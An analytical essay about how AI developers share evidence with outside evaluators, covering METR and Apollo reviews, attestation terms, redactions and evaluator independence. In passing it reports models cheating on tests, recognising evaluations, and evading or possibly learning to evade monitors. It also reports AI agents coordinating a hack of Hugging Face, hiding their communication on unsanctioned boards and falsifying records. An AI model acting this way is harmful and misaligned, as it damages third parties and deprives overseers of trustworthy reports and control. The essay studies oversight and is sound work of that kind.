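The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. If a developer makes the release decision alone, no comparable penalty backs a more honest report. The trial tested what auditors told a regulator, so it is most relevant to what evaluators tell governments or the public. Nobody ran backchecks on what the plants told their auditors. To test an AI developer's candour in the same way, someone would have to check a random sample of its answers to an evaluator against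 its internal records.

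## What AI developers and evaluators have told each other

Published accounts of AI evaluations record some of what developers have told evaluators, but they are weaker evidence than the unannounced re-measurements in Gujarat because they come from the parties themselves. METR has published the most detail, enough to ask about most exchanges what the developer told the evaluator, whether the evaluator could check it, and whether the evaluator's conclusion or the release decision changed.

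An evaluator can change its conclusion without learning anything new about the model if the developer persuades it to interpret an old result differently. Accounts of these talks are most useful when they distinguish new evidence from a new interpretation of existing results.

### Assurances about the evaluator's own tests

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) covers its evaluation of GPT-5 before OpenAI released the model. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about assumptions METR's assessment depended on. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements and monitoring results weren't misleading.

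Such answers inform the evaluator about the accuracy of its own tests, so they don't fit neatly into the two-vote model, where each side reports its own test results. Suppose an evaluator with a caution of 0.85 has a safe signal and believes the signal's accuracy is 0.8. It puts the probability of "safe" at 0.80 and votes to hold. If the developer's assurances raise its estimate of that accuracy to 0.9, without any new tests, the same signal gives a probability of 0.90 and the evaluator votes for release.

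METR could read the model's reasoning, but how much the reasoning revealed depended partly on how OpenAI had trained the model. A developer that punishes a model for incriminating thoughts may teach it to hide them. An evaluator that can read the reasoning may therefore still have to rely on the developer's attestation about training, which it can't check. The public could check even less. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote in a comment on the LessWrong forum that METR had left out of its public report the specific language of the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning and some context about an interim report it gave OpenAI on 1 August. He added that these omissions did not affect METR's conclusions.

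When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could again read the model's raw reasoning, but it had to take OpenAI's benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and accounts of internal incidents largely on trust. METR's own time-horizon estimate was unreliable, so it relied on those scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

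The incidents counted against the model because they included a higher rate of attempts to deceive or to get around restrictions, but METR found them reassuring about OpenAI. METR reasoned that since OpenAI's monitoring had caught this fairly open misbehaviour and the company had reported it, OpenAI would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection.

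An evaluator that reasons this way gives developers a reason to share bad news. But the developer still chooses which incidents to share, and a company that reports only its milder cases may look the same to outsiders as one with excellent monitoring. METR acknowledged that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are simply getting better at evading the monitors, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

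### Answers that changed a reviewer's mind

METR's reviews of two Anthropic reports are more revealing, because METR recorded how its objections changed. In each report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as secretly corrupting safety research.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and sample data from earlier tests. It also completed an assurance checklist and let METR interview key employees. METR asked follow-up questions about the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model, and about whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents behind it. A false denial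 that anyone had done so would be risky, since the employee could contradict it.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some issues in the final version were new, so the exchange had settled more of the original ones than the difference between these totals. Anthropic's private evidence mattered most for Opus 4.1, where METR agreed that the low-risk conclusion extended to the model based on information Anthropic had redacted from the public report. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic then published some details of what it had shared.

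After the talks, METR still thought that Opus 4 could be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss, although it considered this unlikely. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with its reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and that it preferred to publish rather than wait for consensus.

The exchange about Claude Opus 4.6 took three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March 2026, and Anthropic answered questions on more than two dozen points. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the effect of several answers:

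- Anthropic had tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, but had withheld the score because it did not trust the result. It told METR privately that the score was low, and METR dropped its objection.
- METR wanted evidence on whether the model's written reasoning mentions its decisions to cheat. Anthropic replied that on one set of tasks it generally does, and METR dropped that objection too.
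- METR doubted the evidence that Anthropic's training tasks did not reward seeking power. After Anthropic shared more results from an automated scan of the tasks, METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. It also learned that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, which Anthropic had then covered with a basic human review.
- Anthropic disclosed flaws in an experiment on completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that skill and slightly more worried about undetected errors in other experiments.
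- Anthropic described how the scale and training of Opus 4.6 differed from those of its predecessor. Combined with METR's own uncertain measurements, this convinced METR that the older model's good behaviour was not strong evidence about the new one.

Anthropic's statements gave METR facts it did not have, some of which weakened Anthropic's case. But METR took several of these facts on trust. For example, it dropped the objection about cheating because Anthropic told it what the model's reasoning contained.

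None of these points was likely to overturn METR's overall verdict that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR also judged that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions. In Case 2, too, a developer can freely admit bad news as long as the evaluator's probability of "safe" stays above its threshold. Anthropic's candour on lesser points is therefore only weak evidence of how candid it would be if one answer could decide a release.

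METR also shared evidence with the developer. It reported 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated on METR's time-horizon tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not tested the two models in quite the same way. It also had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was switched off.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one that private answers had already resolved. Seven of the nine concerned the quality of Anthropic's reasoning. For example, Anthropic had not explained why poisoned training data would struggle to compete with clean data. The revision probably improved the argument more than the evidence. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so outsiders can see what it thought before Anthropic responded, and recommended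 that readers use the earlier one.

### Statements that only framed existing results

METR also thought that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 overstated a survey result. To show that the model could not yet do a junior researcher's job, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 staff surveyed believed it could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to Anthropic's system card, the document it publishes about a model's capabilities and risks, three of the 16 had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them.

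The "0 of 16" figure was accurate as a final count but gave METR no information beyond what was in the system card. METR could challenge it because Anthropic had published the original answers. METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured the five respondents but was unsure how much this mattered.

*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on LessWrong, reports that in one experimental set-up the model sped up a task 427-fold, far above the task's threshold of 100. The essay argues that Anthropic then based its judgement about the model's autonomy mainly on the survey and on staff impressions. METR did not think a small staff survey would reliably catch dangerous new capabilities, and it listed the lack of better evidence as one of its two major disagreements with the report.

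The disagreement continued into the spring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines a post-April version of a different Anthropic risk report. METR again objected to reliance on a survey, citing its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. A test that the model might fail would have been more useful than more survey answers of the same kind, which could not have settled the dispute. METR had recommended developing such tests in March.

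### What evaluators told developers

An evaluator can improve a developer's evidence without running any tests. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI retrained copies of it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. OpenAI gave METR details of the training data, transcripts from a trial on an older model, and a draft paper on the method. METR (2025) responded with 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

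One recommendation was to recheck ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. The test mattered because OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline in the other three biology tests. An earlier version of ProtocolQA turned out to have overstated models' performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. OpenAI also added biology procedures with deliberate errors to its retraining data.

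OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the exchange as a success in which reviewers found gaps relevant to the decision and OpenAI addressed them. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's totals add up to eight. METR agreed that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations but considered the sixth only partly addressed.

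In that recommendation, METR had asked for clear criteria for when a model's biological or cyber capabilities count as "High". OpenAI first replied that it uses a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could not check this. An evaluator that doesn't know the developer's threshold can't tell which test results would change the developer's decision.

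OpenAI had also limited what METR could recommend. The company would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so METR could not recommend an experiment that needed months. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

Less is public about developers' exchanges with government institutes. In its account, OpenAI mentions working with the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but names no flaw that either institute found and no resulting fix. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report contains one example involving the UK institute. Anthropic's earlier models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in the institute's tests. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had improved significantly. METR at first wanted more analysis of the cause, but dropped the point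 after Anthropic explained it privately. The explanation is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the institute's findings prompted the improvement.

#### Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026 but declined to give a formal assessment. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (gentic.news, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that preliminary testing had found no "egregious misalignment". However, the model so often recognised that it was being tested that Apollo could not draw meaningful conclusions from its behaviour.

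A clean result would have been only weak evidence that the model was safe. As a rough illustration, suppose a safe model behaves well in 98 per cent of Apollo's scenarios, and an unsafe model that recognises most of them as tests behaves well in 90 per cent. Good behaviour in one scenario then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only about 1.09.

Anthropic therefore learned more from Apollo's refusal about the accuracy of the test than about the safety of the model. The refusal was still useful, because a formal report of "no egregious misalignment found" might have sounded reassuring. METR independently raised the same concern about Anthropic's own tests. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticizes Anthropic for treating Apollo's decision as a minor procedural matter rather than a warning.

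Anthropic alone decided to release a model that recognises the tests. Under a rule of "no evidence, no approval", the release would have had to wait for better tests.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine its evidence at its offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and how they obtained them.

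The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI also gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. It first provided about 285 agent transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly and provided 1,196, some of which were in the first batch. In total, the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' raw reasoning.

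The investigators used the larger set to test whether the evidence was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. An evaluator worried about selective disclosure could use the same method if it has a second record to compare with the files it receives.

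The investigators took other claims on trust. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. OpenAI also attested that no critical step was missing from the records for the ten days after 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator access to an internal system. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

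Some doubt would have remained even if OpenAI had been completely honest. There was so much text that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified part of their records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small tests that were easy to spot.

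The investigators revised and expanded their report significantly after their second and third visits gave them extra evidence. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

Before publication, OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also cut various figures, as well as information about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they point out in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

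Under the agreed scope, the investigators were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or internal investigation, or to ask how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that a thorough investigation requires complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to run every model involved and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR's investigators got most of the transcripts and interviews, but could not run every model involved or search the training data. They could describe what the agents had done and thought, but could not explain why training had made them behave that way.

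The investigation also raises a question about what OpenAI told METR in June. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, does not mention them. It is unclear whether OpenAI had noticed the boards by then. If it had not, an honest answer to METR's questions would have left them out, and the omission would reflect a failure of the monitoring that METR had just cited as a reason for reassurance.

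### Did any release decision change?

None of these accounts describes a developer that held, delayed or restricted a release because of what an evaluator told it.

| Exchange | What the developer shared | Could the evaluator check it? | Effect on the evaluator's conclusion | Documented effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR, 2025 | reasoning, checklist answers | reasoning yes, answers largely on trust | more confidence in its own results | none |
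| gpt-oss-120b, METR, 2025 | draft method, data details, transcripts | partly; thresholds not shared | five of six urgent requests met | none; tests changed |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR, 2025 | unredacted report, internal review, interviews | partly | fewer objections, same verdict | none; models already public |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo, 2026 | access to the model | yes, but the model recognised tests | no formal assessment | none |
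| Claude Opus 4.6, METR, 2026 | unredacted report, private answers | partly | fewer objections, same verdict | none; model already public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, 2026 | reasoning, scores, incidents, questionnaire | reasoning yes, the rest largely on trust | scores helped replace an unreliable estimate | none |
| Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood, 2026 | transcripts, message board, staff | mostly | report revised twice | no release pending |

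METR reviewed Anthropic's reports after the models had been released. It said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer voting before release would not have had that evidence.

Even honest talks won't change a release decision if the evaluator's evidence agrees with the developer's, so an unchanged decision doesn't prove that the talks failed. The exchanges did change other things, including the tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b and the arguments Anthropic published.

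### The exchanges nobody sees

These cases are not a random sample. METR can test a public model without its developer's help, but it can learn the developer's private evidence only if the developer agrees to share it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's published evaluations and marks those done in partnership with a developer, including one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The list can't show requests that developers refused or talks that broke down. OpenAI and Anthropic also had the power to block at least some of what METR wrote about their private evidence.

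Selective publication can distort the picture badly. Suppose evaluators privately disagree with developers about the overall risk in half of all exchanges, and developers allow publication of every favourable review but only one in five of the others. Five out of six published reviews would then support the developer. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in both sabotage reviews. This may be because the risks were low, but the published record alone can't rule out selection.

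Evaluators may also soften what they publish to keep developers talking. The investigators at OpenAI wrote that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive findings.

These documents all describe individual cases, and none systematically measures how informative developers' statements are. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report comes closest, because it records which objections private answers removed or reduced. For a systematic study, the evaluator would have to record its probability that the model is safe before and after each answer, in every exchange, including those that never lead to a public report.

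Bayes' rule provides a check on such records. An evaluator that has a safe signal and puts the probability of "safe" at 0.80 should expect an honest developer with an accuracy of 0.8 to say "safe" 68 per cent of the time, which would raise that probability to 0.94, and "unsafe" 32 per cent of the time, which would lower it to 0.50. The average of the two, weighted by how often they occur, is 0.80. An evaluator that interprets answers correctly should therefore find that, over many exchanges, they leave its confidence unchanged on average. If developers' answers almost always made it more confident, it would be trusting them too much or would have started out too pessimistic.

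## The terms on which evaluators hear and report information

An evaluator can report only what the developer has agreed to show it and let it publish. Until recently, these agreements were often loose. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement in which METR described informal trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments.

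After the Hugging Face attack, both companies promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that these evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The terms that followed differ most in who may speak to the evaluator and whether readers find out when something is missing.

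### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

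METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those at the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public.
- Those at the third have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

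SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the first level. Anthropic could block an unfavourable review, but it has announced that the review is under way, so readers would at least notice if the review never appeared.

At METR's level, Anthropic has no veto over findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover.

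METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, gives some idea of how redaction works in practice. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the review, a broader power than it described in October, possibly because the work had begun under earlier terms. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's redaction rights therefore did not keep a partly unfavourable conclusion out of the review. This is only one case, and METR still agreed with Anthropic on the main question.

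The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own proposals for such arrangements. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. METR also recommends three assessments. The first would examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The second would examine whether agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected, and the third would measure how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

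### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcements at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of the questions it could not assess.

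METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have preliminarily agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two plan to continue for about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results inform release decisions. That part of the programme is closest to the two-vote model. But according to Mowshowitz, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.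 It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms are the best documented of the four, so they are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic. Some details come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | risks, incidents and practices | four claims, for agreed models, periods and questions |
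| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to |
| Excluded material | customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | anything OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Redactions | narrowly defined | can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
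| What the evaluator can say about redactions | can question them publicly | can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic lists the kinds of information it excludes, so METR can tell in advance what it won't see. OpenAI instead lists its reasons for withholding information, which are harder to check. If OpenAI withholds a training record to protect intellectual property, Apollo can't easily tell whether the record would also have been embarrassing.

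Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Staff don't write those messages for evaluators, so the messages would be a good check on what the same people say in interviews. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

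Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the access is nothing like an employee's. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### The attestation clause

Apollo can't simply publish what an OpenAI employee tells it. Under its agreement, a remark made in conversation can lead to one of three results:

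1. Apollo establishes the fact independently, for example from training records or its own tests, and can publish it.
2. Apollo can't establish it, and OpenAI provides a formal attestation. Apollo can then publish it.
3. OpenAI declines to attest. Apollo can't publish the information, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The clause is useful to both OpenAI and Apollo. An engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts, and OpenAI has a legitimate interest in correcting errors before publication. Apollo gets a company statement that OpenAI can't later dismiss as one person's opinion.

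An attestation still isn't a verifiable statement, because Apollo asks for one when it can't establish the fact itself. It is useful because it gives the developer more to lose by lying. In Case 3 of the two-vote model, a developer with an unsafe signal gains 0.064 on average by claiming "safe". If one false attestation in ten is eventually exposed, a penalty of 0.64 cancels that gain. This is slightly less than the 0.7 that the same developer loses when a safe model is held. Apollo's description of the clause includes no penalty, so any deterrent has to come from damage to OpenAI's reputation or from the courts.

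The third result matters because an evaluator's readers normally can't see what a developer has declined to say. How much they should infer from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose an employee reassures Apollo that the monitors worked throughout a training run, and Apollo thinks the remark is equally likely to be true or false. If OpenAI never attests to a false remark and declines to attest to one true remark in ten, a refusal lowers the probability that the remark is true from 0.50 to 0.09. If it declines to attest to nine true remarks in ten, the probability falls only to 0.47.

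OpenAI could therefore make its refusals uninformative by refusing routinely, but it would then lose the benefit of attesting to good news. California sued the company in the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The lawsuit may also lead OpenAI to decline to sign an accurate statement because its lawyers worry about how a court would read it.

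A refusal to attest is harder to interpret when the remark is damaging. If an employee says that a monitor was switched off for a week, OpenAI might decline to attest because the remark is wrong or because it is right. Apollo knows what the employee said, but its readers know only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and may not be able to tell whether it was reassuring or alarming. Apollo could reduce this problem by asking OpenAI the same questions whatever it hears in interviews, and publishing the list with a note of which ones OpenAI answered. OpenAI would have to agree that the questions are not confidential.

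A sincere attestation can still be wrong, because OpenAI can attest only to what it knows, and it may not know about misbehaviour that its monitors missed. An attestation can also be worded so narrowly that it is true but doesn't answer the question. For example, "no monitor reported an attempt at subversion" would be true even if the monitors weren't running.

The clause doesn't address conversations that never take place. OpenAI selects the interviewees, and Apollo must direct follow-up questions about confidential information through the company. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. When Apollo asks for an attestation, the subject of the request may reveal who raised it, especially if few people knew. Employees therefore have to trust that their employer won't hold speaking to Apollo against them.

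### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Dismissals at OpenAI a few weeks earlier had made that trust harder to maintain. The company confirmed on 1 October that it had fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three and the company disagree about why they were fired.

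OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The article also mentioned an unattributed allegation that they had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. In a longer statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the three had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not identify the information or say who had received it in either statement.

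Two of the three researchers linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

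Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, and he called the stated reason a pretext. The three fired researchers also denied being the source of a press article about security concerns around OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

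These accounts may partly describe the same conversations. An employee could tell an evaluator something he considered necessary for its work but the company considered outside the agreed procedure. Without knowing what the information was, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified.

The effect on candour depends more on what the remaining staff believe than on who is right. Wang wrote that employees would conclude anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. OpenAI tried to reassure staff by saying it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and that many of its researchers already work productively with outside organisations. But for an employee who doesn't know which conversations broke the rules, the safest course is to say little.

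An evaluator could learn much less from interviews if staff are afraid to speak, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose five interviewees know about any serious problem that exists, and each would independently mention it with probability 0.3. All five would stay silent about a real problem only 17 per cent of the time, so hearing nothing should reduce the evaluator's odds of a problem by a factor of about six. If fear lowers the probability to 0.05, all five would stay silent 77 per cent of the time, and hearing nothing should reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.3. The silent interviews would look the same in both cases, so an evaluator that didn't know how frightened the staff were would find them much too reassuring.

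Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but it did not simply do so. A 22 October report in METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI then signed the November agreement with METR. According to Mowshowitz, all three former employees still criticised the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and said the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

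### Secrecy, security and independence

Reuters reported, in the article that NDTV carried, that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. In its announcement, it argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

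Attackers can also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial costs. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions such as restricting most services to approved devices and letting researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to access.

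These risks justify some limits better than others. A developer that worries about theft can have evaluators work on its own computers, as Anthropic does, without reducing what they see. Excluding model architecture protects a valuable secret and may only slightly hinder a study of incidents. Limiting interviews to selected employees is harder to defend on security grounds if the evaluators are bound to confidentiality and the developer can redact their report. An engineer could still reveal a design secret in an interview, but could also help evaluators discover a problem they hadn't known to ask about.

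When the evidence behind a conclusion is redacted, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement because they can't see how it reached that conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for readers to rely on such trust. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Readers who trust a financial auditor can rely on the verdict because the profession largely agrees on what it means, whereas two competent AI evaluators might disagree about the same training records. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.

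If evaluators have the right to report that a redaction affected a conclusion, they can show readers where they are relying on the evaluator's word, but readers still can't check whether the evaluator was correct.

### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator's independence matters more when readers can see less of the evidence. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But developers still choose their evaluators, and some developers have other business with them.

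METR takes no payment for its evaluations. It states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates. It still depends on developers for free computing and access, and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

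Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is in a weaker position. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that funding standards are not settled and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

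The two-vote model shows how little money it might take to matter. Suppose an evaluator suffers an extra loss *c* whenever it holds a model, perhaps because it risks losing other contracts. It then prefers release if

*q*(1 − *b*) < (1 − *q*)*b* + *c*,

which simplifies to *b* > *q* − *c*. The evaluator in Case 3 has a caution of 0.85 and holds at a probability of 0.80, so a commercial loss of 0.06 is enough to make it approve. Readers who know about the tie can allow for it only roughly, because they don't know how large *c* is. And if the evaluator only advises, the same pressure affects the wording of its report, where it is harder to notice than in a vote.

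Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its engagement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such a relationship matters less for Goodfire than it would for Apollo, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings and want to know what is wrong with their models. An evaluator whose report is meant to reassure the public lacks this protection. Auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a package of changes that included payment from a central pool and random checks on their work, but neither developer has announced anything similar.
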